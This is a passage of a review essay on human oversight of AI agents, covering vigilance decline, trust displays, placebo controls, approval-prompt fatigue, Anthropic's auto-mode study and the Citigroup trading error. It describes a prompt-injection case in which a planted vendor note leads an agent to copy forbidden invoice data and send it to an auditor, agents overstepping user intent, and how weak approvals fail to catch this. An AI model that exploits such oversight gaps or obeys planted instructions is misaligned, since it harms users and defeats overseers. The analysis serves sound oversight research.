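An operator who believes the dashboard will skip the checks, which is the right decision given the figure it shows. But given the real fault rate, the operator is complacent, which means checking an automated system less often than its faults warrant. Telling this operator to pay more attention wouldn't help, because if m were 0.99, even a perfect check would be worth only $1. With the true figure, a check pays for itself if it finds more than one in six of the remaining faults, so even a tired operator should make it. The two figures lead to different decisions because they fall on either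 side of the break-even point, an m of about 0.92.

The operator is also unlikely to discover the true fault rate by spot-checking, because at that rate it takes about 556 checks on average to find one fault. An operator who checks 50 jobs and finds no faults has learned very little but may well feel reassured.

The formula treats d as fixed, but research on vigilance suggests that it falls as faults become rarer and as the shift goes on. The formula also leaves out the harm from false alarms and the value of what the operator learns about the agent from a check. Most dashboards show a tick or the word "reviewed" instead of a value for m, so the operator has to guess the value.

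### Whether supervising agents erodes skill

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say that oversight takes sustained attention, knowledge of the work and critical judgement, and that long use of automated systems weakens all three because people no longer do the work that maintained them. The people who supervise agents also use them, so they lose the abilities that supervision requires.

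Developers often train and evaluate AI agents on signals from users, including approvals, which can create a feedback loop. A tired operator may approve a confident, easily skimmed summary that an alert one would have questioned. If training counts that approval as a success, agents will produce more such summaries, making careful review even less likely.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Research on automation supports the claim that people disengage from systems that seldom need them. For agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely heavily on developers' accounts of tedious reviewing and on interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. In those interviews, experienced developers described relying on an agent's plan to predict what it would do. That shortcut is risky because agents don't always follow their plans, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found. But developers who report taking shortcuts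 may not have lost the ability to do better.

As further evidence, one study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But the study examined essay-writing rather than supervision, and brain connectivity doesn't measure how many faults someone catches. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves call it "potential".

There is also some evidence against a quick loss of skill. In a separate experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people alternate between ten minutes of manual control and ten minutes with one task automated. People performed no worse when they returned to manual control, even after four rounds. Ten-minute periods are far too short to show the effects of months of delegation, but the result suggests that people monitored poorly in the simulator because of where they directed their attention,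 not because they had lost ability.

To test the stronger claim, researchers would have to follow the same operators for months, give them comparable faults to find at the start and end, and compare them with a group that kept doing the work by hand. Mitchell and colleagues don't describe such a study of agents. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the job is running. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt.

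### Three months of reviewing a study assistant

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz et al., 2026), one of the few studies of overseers in their ordinary jobs, found a problem with motivation. It followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides teaching, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant, and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The assistant was a chatbot, so this is closer to reviewing an agent's logs afterwards than to supervising an agent as it works.

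The tutors found the task manageable but repetitive, and several called it boring or tiring. Their main complaint was that they couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. Mostly it didn't, because the lecturer wanted to judge its quality before letting it affect students. The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do, and one noticed that they had objected to something in one conversation and to its opposite in another.

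In week nine, Faas and colleagues added five features to the interface and revised the assistant's instructions based on the tutors' feedback. Tutors particularly liked a filter for choosing conversations and a page for sharing them with colleagues. Seven of the eight then rated their sense of mastery higher, but their doubts about whether the work mattered persisted, and all but one rated the task as no more sociable than before. These ratings are only suggestive because they come from eight people who used the new interface for about three weeks.

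The study measured how tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's errors they caught. It could hardly have counted those without an agreed standard for what an error was. The popular filter let tutors pick the most stimulating conversations, which they valued. This may have kept them alert, but they would be less likely to see errors in dull conversations. At the minimum rate, eight tutors would read at most 480 conversations in twelve weeks, about a fifth of the 2,493 interactions, so it matters a good deal which ones they choose.

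Checking every output also has problems. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating.

### Planted faults and feedback

Overseers who never learn how well they are doing can at least get feedback on test items. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, participants worked through 900 trials in 18 minutes. Sensitivity fell considerably between the first and last blocks for those without feedback, by an average of 1.09 times the spread of individual changes, compared with 0.40 times for those who received periodic feedback. The feedback group also maintained their hit rate and became less cautious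 than the others did. This was a short laboratory task in which every trial had a known correct answer.

In real supervision, nobody knows the right answer for most items, so an organisation has to plant some whose answers it knows. Many airports do this with threat image projection, which inserts stored images of bombs and other threats into X-rays of passengers' bags. Officers then see threats more often and get feedback on their performance. But Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some of the inserted images look artificial, which could undermine the method. Officers might learn to recognise the artificial look instead of the threats themselves.

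Planting targets has a mixed record of improving detection. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets, including slowing them down, having them search in pairs and mixing in more common targets. Only bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting catch trials, which are cases with a known answer, did not lead people to find more targets than having two people screen each case.

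Planting faults is also of limited use to an operator whose agent leaves only three faults in every 1,000 jobs. Raising the visible fault rate to 10%, a level at which people still miss many targets, would mean planting faults in 97 more of those jobs, so nearly all the faults the operator found would be fakes. A second independent check might be better value. In the example above, it would be worth $7.20 per job, still more than its $5 cost, provided that the second person didn't tend to miss the same faults as the first.

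Planted faults are more clearly useful for measurement. If an operator catches 80% of faults, a test with ten planted faults has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, and a test with 100 has one of 4 points. A handful of tests therefore gives little information about one person, though it may be enough to expose a badly overstated dashboard. Planted faults can also test the automated check. If 20 are planted, a check that catches 99% of faults has an 82% chance of finding them all, while one that catches 70% has less than one chance in 1,000. This is far quicker than waiting for real faults, but it works only if the planted faults resemble the real ones.

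Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in agents' output and giving operators who miss one a break, a different task or retraining. Researchers have already planted commands in coding agents' work to see whether people would approve them. Outside a laboratory, the organisation also has to remove any planted errors the operator misses. For example, it has to remove a false hotel bill from an expense report before the finance department pays it.

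### Rotation and prompts at risky moments

The main reason to rotate operators is that vigilance declines over a watch. If half of that decline comes in the first 15 minutes, rotating every half hour is too late to prevent much of it, and CASRA describes screeners whose performance was already slipping after ten minutes. But those screeners watched a continuous stream of images, while an agent's operator may check a job for five minutes and then do something else, so a screener's timetable doesn't transfer directly. At each handover, the new operator also has to work out what the agent has done so far. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation and enforced breaks but don't report a trial of either with AI agents.

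Prompts at moments of risk are meant to direct the operator's attention to where it matters most. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking the operator what assumption an approval rests on, or requiring explicit verification before a consequential step. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that such interventions can reduce people's reliance on wrong AI advice, though Mitchell and colleagues note that users may dislike them. That research concerned people making decisions with AI advice, and the effect may differ for people supervising an agent that runs for an hour. Timing probably matters too, since the extra care that Dissanayake and colleagues saw after a visible failure seemed to fade within a task or two.

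Someone also has to decide which moments are risky, and an overstated figure can distort that decision. With the numbers used earlier, a $5 check pays for itself whenever the possible loss exceeds about $2,800. A designer who believed that the automation caught 99% of faults would set the threshold at about $83,000, and the operator would get no prompt to check when the possible loss was between those two amounts.

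## How displays affect trust in the system

An operator who trusts an agent will usually check it less. A new display can raise that trust even when the agent itself has not improved. The maker may welcome this, because people use products they trust, but the operator may then miss more faults.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on trust between people and in machines. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone who is vulnerable reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting an agent's work without checking it. The two often go together, but an operator who distrusts an agent may still accept its work for lack of time, and one who trusts it may check anyway because the company requires it. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire and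 reliance with a record of what people accept and reject.

People can rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty didn't step in when the ship's automated navigation failed, and it drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Trust calibration is the match between how much a person relies on a system and how reliable it is.

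Trust can be well calibrated on average and still be too high for some tasks. Lee and See also ask whether trust changes as much as the system's ability does (resolution) and whether it is specific to particular functions and moments. Suppose an expense agent enters 900 domestic receipts with 99% accuracy and 100 foreign ones with 80% accuracy. A badge reading "97% accurate" is correct for the whole batch, but 20 of the 29 errors are in the foreign receipts. An operator who checks the 100 foreign receipts will see 20 errors, compared with about three in a random 100.

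More trust can also leave people no better at telling good work from bad. In another invented example, a company redesigns the screen on which users accept or reject an agent's outputs:

| | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 95% | 98% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Gap | 15 points | 8 points |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.80 | 0.77 |

Users would probably say that they trust the agent more with the new screen. They accept more correct outputs, but their acceptance of wrong ones has risen faster, so the gap between the two rates has nearly halved. Their sensitivity, which in signal detection theory measures how well they tell correct outputs from wrong ones, has barely changed, so the new screen has mostly made them more willing to accept outputs, whether correct or wrong.

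Whether that matters depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 100 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong, users of the new screen reject 27 fewer correct outputs and accept 10 more wrong ones. Their share of right decisions rises from 87.5% to 89.2%, which a company could report as an improvement. But if accepting a wrong output does more than 2.7 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the company is worse off. If half the outputs were wrong, even the share of right decisions would fall, from 57.5% to 54%.

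### What people take from a display

People can base trust on a system's record, on how it works or on what its designers built it to do. Lee and See call these performance, process and purpose, and a display can inform an operator about all three. It can also raise trust through details that have little to do with any of them. Lee and See cite a survey of more than 1,400 people in which a website's credibility depended heavily on features such as a listed address and photographs of the organisation. In experiments, more realistic images led people to rely more on a system that pointed out targets, and pilots were more likely to follow an aid blindly when it included detailed pictures. Screenshots in an agent's trace could have a similar effect even when nobody examines them, though the experiments didn't test that.

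Displays can also help people judge how much to rely on a system. In one experiment, researchers varied the brightness of several information sources according to their reliability, and participants gave more weight to the reliable ones. Pilots who knew that a tool for predicting aircraft movements was imperfect divided their attention more appropriately between its predictions and the raw data.

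Trusting a system too much or too little at first can be hard to correct. People monitor automation less when they trust it highly, so they may miss its faults and trust it even more. If they distrust it, they may stop using it and never find out that it has improved. Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust", partly by showing how a system has performed in different situations.

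### Controls that do nothing

Some interfaces offer what researchers call placebo controls, which have no effect or a different effect from the one advertised. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues used interviews and an online experiment to study settings for social media feeds. People were more satisfied with a feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. They also often blamed themselves when the feed didn't match what they had asked for, even if the control worked at random.

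*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of this work with 762 people from a representative panel of US households. Participants browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had an identical slider that showed a random selection, and others had no setting. Another group had a button that only swapped the first two threads, to test whether people enjoy clicking for its own sake.

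Vaccaro and colleagues found that a placebo slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. In the newer experiment by Hsu and colleagues, the largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points, between the working slider and a shuffled feed with no setting. The researchers couldn't rule out a true difference of zero.

The increase in satisfaction appeared only among people who used a slider, and most didn't. Of those given the placebo, 28% tried it. Using it raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and people who felt more in control were more satisfied. The swap button had no practical effect, so Hsu and colleagues think satisfaction rose because people expected the slider to improve the feed. But participants chose whether to use it, so this comparison is weaker than one between randomly assigned groups.

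Part of the earlier, larger effect may not have been a placebo effect. Vaccaro and colleagues showed ten posts at a time, so moving even a broken slider gave people new posts to read. In the later experiment, participants could see new posts by scrolling.

Experiments on other kinds of false belief have also had mixed results. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, told people that an AI system was adjusting the difficulty of word puzzles to suit them, when no such system existed. The description raised their expectations, and in the second of two experiments it also raised their ratings of their own performance, but it did not significantly affect their error rate in either experiment.

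In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) tested a task closer to supervision. They asked 107 people to review a system that marked faces in photographs and was right 80% of the time. Half were told, falsely, that the system would learn from their feedback between rounds. Being told this made no significant difference to their trust in the system or their estimates of its accuracy. The participants may have been only partly convinced, since they rated their agreement that the system used their feedback correctly at an average of 4.7 out of 7.

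How participants responded to errors mattered more. Some only marked each result right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes around the faces. Those who redrew the boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse, although its accuracy never changed. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that time spent correcting errors makes them easier to remember. Real control can therefore leave people with too little trust, because it makes them deal more closely with the system's faults.

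Research has also weakened the broader claim that people feel in control whenever they have a choice. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people, in which having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get the result they wanted. A fake button on a dashboard may therefore not reassure operators much.

### A small amount of real control

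A control that works can have a much larger effect on whether people use a system. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how real high school students had ranked on a maths test. Participants could use their own predictions or a statistical model's, and earned more money for greater accuracy. The researchers told them that the model was off by an average of 17.5 percentiles.

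In the first experiment, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. In a second experiment, with 816 people online, the researchers varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

| Permitted change to each forecast | Participants who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
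| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |

A limit of two percentiles is tiny compared with an average error of 17.5, but it produced most of the increase. Participants with that limit changed the forecasts by an average of only 1.3 percentiles.

The extra reliance helped here because the model predicted better than most people did. In both experiments, participants who could adjust the forecasts made smaller errors overall than those who couldn't, mainly because more of them used the model.

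In a third experiment, people who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts rated it more highly relative to themselves afterwards. In the next round, 30% of them chose to use it without adjustments, compared with 12% of people who had previously had to accept its forecasts unchanged. Some of this difference may arise because people in the second group made no forecasts of their own and so had no feedback on how inaccurate they might be. If the effect is real, a small control can increase trust in parts of a system that the control doesn't affect.

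### How far these results apply to agents

A social media feed has no correct answer and is meant in large part to satisfy its users, so a person who enjoys a randomly sorted feed has lost little. But an operator who feels comfortable with a broken stop control may lose a database. The experiment by Hsu and colleagues also lasted only a minute, while an operator may use the same dashboard for months and eventually learn that a control is useless.

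Social media settings and controls for AI agents are most alike in that people often can't tell whether a setting has worked. Hsu and colleagues point out that many social media settings have vague, delayed or unverifiable effects. The same is true of an agent's permission setting if the operator never sees the actions it blocks, and of a stop control that nobody has pressed. In a follow-up with 123 Twitter users, people who had a slider and didn't touch it still felt more in control than people with no slider, though they were no more satisfied. An unused stop button might also make an operator feel more in control.

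People's tendency to blame themselves could matter more than the extra satisfaction. If an agent ignores a permission and operators assume they set it incorrectly, they may not report the fault. Vaccaro and colleagues observed this kind of self-blame with feeds, but it would need testing at work, where people may be quicker to complain.

The forecasting experiments resemble the decision to delegate a job to an agent, because in both cases a person chooses between doing the work and giving it to a system that sometimes makes mistakes. But the forecasting model made many similar predictions with a known average error, and participants could correct each one by a fixed amount. An agent may complete hundreds of jobs correctly and then pay the wrong supplier. Dietvorst and colleagues provide good evidence that slight control encourages people to use a system, but they didn't test whether this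 control helps people catch a rare, serious fault.

### Confidence scores and explanations

Some systems give a confidence score with each output. A score is calibrated if outputs marked 90% are right about 90% of the time. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, cites earlier work showing that modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated. Even a calibrated score doesn't help the operator choose which jobs to check if the agent is right 90% of the time and marks every job 90%.

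Confidence scores sometimes improve decisions. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites 2020 research by Tschandl and colleagues in which medical diagnoses were more accurate when the AI showed its confidence. In the paper's own experiment, however, confidence was a weak predictor of whether people switched to the AI's answer. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

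A system's certainty can affect people's confidence in their decisions more than its correctness does. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people rated that confidence on a seven-point scale. Their ratings were about a quarter of a point higher when the AI was more certain, but only about 0.14 points higher when its advice was right instead of wrong. Adding an explanation changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the system.

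Other experiments have found that explanations raise confidence without improving accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw an AI prediction, and then an explanation. Their average confidence was 3.66 at the start, 3.61 after the prediction and 3.81 after the explanation. Accuracy did not improve further with the explanation, ending at 48.8%. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes similar experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people. Longer explanations from a language model made participants more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

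Explanations seem to help when they expose a possible mistake. According to *AI, Take the Wheel*, Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that showing where and why an AI might fail improved reliance more than a generic account of its reasoning. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites research in which people became better at deciding what to delegate when an explanation showed how the model's reasoning differed from their own.

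A "94% confident" label on the Lisbon hotel receipt would give an operator little to check, and a long account of how the agent reads receipts could falsely reassure them. A note that the receipt is in euros would reveal the error.

People consider their own ability when deciding whether to rely on a system, so even a good display won't fully determine reliance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of confidence before seeing the AI's answer was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation. Operators may reject the system's correct work when they are overconfident, or accept a mistake they had noticed when they are unsure.

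These experiments mostly involved one piece of advice at a time. An agent's operator may have to judge many linked actions after the agent has carried them out, so the size of each effect could be quite different. But the general problem probably carries over to agents, since people who checked agents' traces also showed a clearer gain in confidence than in accuracy.

### The "human in the loop" label

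Organisations often reassure people that there is a "human in the loop", meaning a person takes part in the system's decisions. There is little direct evidence on how this label affects trust, and most of it comes from asking members of the public about government services.

In an online experiment, Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo tested whether people trust AI in public services more when they are assured that humans are still involved (University of Tokyo, 2020). *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) reports that the assurance significantly increased trust. It also cites UK surveys by Haesevoets and colleagues in which people strongly preferred to have AI make a recommendation and an official decide.

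These studies asked about the attitudes of people who weren't supervising anything. The results suggest that the label makes a system more acceptable to the public, but they don't establish how it affects an operator who sees "human reviewed" beside an agent's work and has to decide whether to check it again. The operator might reasonably skip the check if the earlier reviewer was careful, but can't tell from the label whether that reviewer approved 300 jobs in an hour.

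Researchers could test the label's effect directly by giving operators identical batches of agent work with a known number of faults and putting the label on half of the batches. If operators caught fewer faults in the labelled batches, the label would have reduced their checking. Researchers could then replace the label with a fuller version, such as "one person checked the total, not the receipts", to see whether operators went back to checking the receipts.

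### The case for reassuring controls

One reasonable argument for making people feel in control is that it comforts them. Hsu and colleagues mention fake crosswalk buttons and "close door" buttons in lifts, which people defend because they give a sense of control and have little effect on anything important. Some researchers call this benevolent deception, assuming that the user would approve of it.

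Another argument is that people can give up on a useful system too quickly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Participants avoided the algorithm even when they had seen it outperform the person. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024), a study of people overseeing a language model agent, notes that people with too little trust may also override correct outputs. If an agent makes fewer mistakes than the employee it assists, a reassuring control that keeps the employee using the agent could prevent errors.

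Feeling in control can change what people do. Hsu and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein in which people with finer control over how they shared information chose to share more of it. An operator who believes that an agent will stop on command may likewise give it access to a payment account or leave it running overnight. Those decisions are sensible only if the control works. A lift passenger who presses a dead button loses a few seconds, but an operator whose stop control fails has accepted a risk because of a false belief and may have turned down other safeguards.

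Getting people to adopt a system is also a weak reason to overstate their control over it. Dietvorst and colleagues gave people a control that worked and told them exactly how little it could change. Participants had to type out a sentence describing what they could and couldn't change, and most of those who could adjust the forecasts still chose the model.

Telling people about a system's faults doesn't necessarily stop them from using it. Lee and See cite research showing that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance, and that a small unpredictable fault can damage trust more than a large constant one. Pickering and colleagues describe UK trials of government chatbots in which clear information about a chatbot's purpose, abilities and limits made people more willing to use it.

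Accurate information will sometimes reduce trust, and some people will then refuse to delegate jobs that the agent would have done well. A company can respond by limiting the agent to work it does reliably or by giving operators a modest control that works. If the company hides the agent's weaknesses instead, operators won't know which jobs to check.

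## Approval prompts and warnings

A company that counts the answers to its agents' approval prompts can report on a dashboard that a human approved every risky action. But clicking "approve" is weak evidence that the person reviewed the action.

### From a proposed action to a click

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has already approved this recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name is ordinary. The user clicks "allow", and the system logs the action as "approved".

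The entry doesn't show whether the user read the request, or whether the agent waited for the answer before acting. Reading the request wouldn't have helped here, because the agent had copied the forbidden data several steps earlier and the prompt showed only the last step. The action that runs may also differ from the one the user approved, which Hossain and colleagues call a known problem in coding agents.

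Prompts for technical work can be just as hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let actions run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a program called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is inside.

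The person answering the prompt is usually busy with the job the agent is helping with. Repeated prompts then lead to what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Many users admit that they don't read permission requests carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports how 107 software practitioners said they handle these requests. Just under half (47.7%) said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

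Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't seem much less likely to approve the agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't, even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much each developer used agents. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did, so most had no second chance to catch a bad approval.

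### What a 97% approval rate shows

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company thinks many of them are clicking by reflex. They may be, but the approval rate can't establish this, because most prompts are probably for harmless commands. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and users refuse 3% of the harmless ones. They would approve 96.9% of prompts if they refused every dangerous command and 97.0% if they refused none of them.

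Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they do push back when they have something substantial to judge. But users often reject a plan to get a better one, while a permission prompt concerns one step in a job they already requested. Even users who read each prompt carefully would probably refuse fewer prompts than plans.

Many users have turned off some or all prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any command and another 43% who allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. The 97% figure covers only the prompts that remain. A dashboard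 could accurately show that a human had answered every prompt even though the riskiest commands ran without one.

### One planted command

To test how well people review approval prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

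The testers caught the command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals also reveal how the two overlapped:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers would have been a poor backup for the software. They refused about 5% of the commands it allowed (6 of 116), compared with 15% of those it blocked. Adding their refusals would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

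Testers also did worse in longer sessions, catching about 17% of the planted commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the research on vigilance, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

Following the same people over time gives better evidence of habituation. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers' early and late decisions on code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into comments. Their approval rate for code written by people fell over the same period. Reviewing code differs from answering prompts, and better agents could explain some of the rise, though it persisted after the researchers controlled for calendar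 time.

The 13.6% figure may be too low for real work. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and 82.2% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But the figure may also be too high, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous and a real agent's mistakes can be much harder to spot.

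Anthropic's article doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so it can't show whether they failed to recognise danger or were just reluctant to object. The 89% is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, since a check that blocked everything would score 100%. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic article, reports that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions sampled from employees' work. The check also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

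Anthropic built the check, commissioned the study and published the results to justify making auto mode the default. It also benefits commercially when agents run longer without interruption. Its data from real use also favour auto mode. Among sessions flagged by its safety system, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users could choose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also had two outside firms test auto mode. None of one firm's attacks succeeded against Claude Code version 2.1.205, but the check missed some of the other firm's attacks.

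These objections cast more doubt on the exact figures than on the comparison between the testers and the check. Real users would have to be more than six times as good as the testers to match the check on those commands. The study is good evidence that ordinary clicking through approval prompts gives little protection. It doesn't show that the check is better than a careful expert, and Anthropic calls the check "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

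### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker clicked through two pop-ups and sent $196 billion of mistaken orders to the firm's trading system. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published their findings two years later.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a trader who meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread across 349 orders. The trader checked the total in one field, but its price feed was down and the software had used −1 as the price, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

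At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings. Only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and reading all 711 would have taken 40 screenfuls. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that the warning about the size of the whole basket was at the bottom. It gave no figure, only the message "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found." The trader could click "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and overrode them without scrolling down.

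A trader could override a soft warning but not a hard block. Sixty-five of the 711 messages were for hard blocks, which stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion. A second pop-up then displayed the value of the other 291 orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Orders were reaching the trading system by 08:56:40, so the trader dealt with both pop-ups in at most 40 seconds.

The system was designed to spread the sales over the day, and its controls suspended most of the orders. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed a strange figure on a separate risk screen and cancelled the rest at 09:10. The firm lost $48 million.

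A shorter or clearer warning might not have prevented this. The second pop-up was short and showed a total more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. The trader also knew the intended amount, which a person approving an agent's action may not. But by then the trader had already seen the expected number and dismissed one set of warnings. Clicking through warnings may also have become a habit on that desk. After a smaller error there in November 2020, a trader said traders frequently received the pop-up involved. Three months earlier, an internal audit had found that managers weren't monitoring whether overrides of soft limits were appropriate.

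The FCA concluded that a hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have stopped every order. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, but the London desk had none. The firm added a $4 billion limit in London eleven days after the error. The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000 for failures in its trading controls that extended well beyond the pop-ups.

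### Fewer prompts, better prompts and fixed limits

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that showing fewer prompts, the simplest remedy for prompt fatigue, doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. For another, a model let some actions through and referred the rest. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and private data.

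| Who decided | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model, then the user | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people who wrote rules mostly put off the decision by choosing "ask", which they did for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, 133 had a person's approval. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control. The session was probably too short to cause much fatigue, so the results may understate the value of fewer prompts. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writers separately, which makes the comparison less reliable than a fully randomised one.

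Cutting prompts by learning from past approvals is risky because, as Salerno and colleagues warn, repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. A "don't ask again" button can turn a single approval into a permanent rule, even if the user gave it only because they were tired.

Designers can instead save prompts for actions that are hard to undo. An agent can usually edit a file without a prompt if an earlier version is saved, but permanently deleting the file should require a person's decision. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of practitioners said they already check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. However, sorting actions one at a time can miss how they combine. Copying invoice rows into a new file is easy to reverse, but once the agent emails that file to the auditor, nobody can take the data back.

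A limit enforced in advance doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces where each file's contents came from, then used it to block actions that broke the user's original instructions. In 120 simulated attacks on one agent, unauthorised actions fell from 52 to 6. The agent also finished 100 of 120 legitimate jobs, down from 104. When the monitor received only part of the activity record, it found 64% of the violations that built up over several steps, down from 86%.

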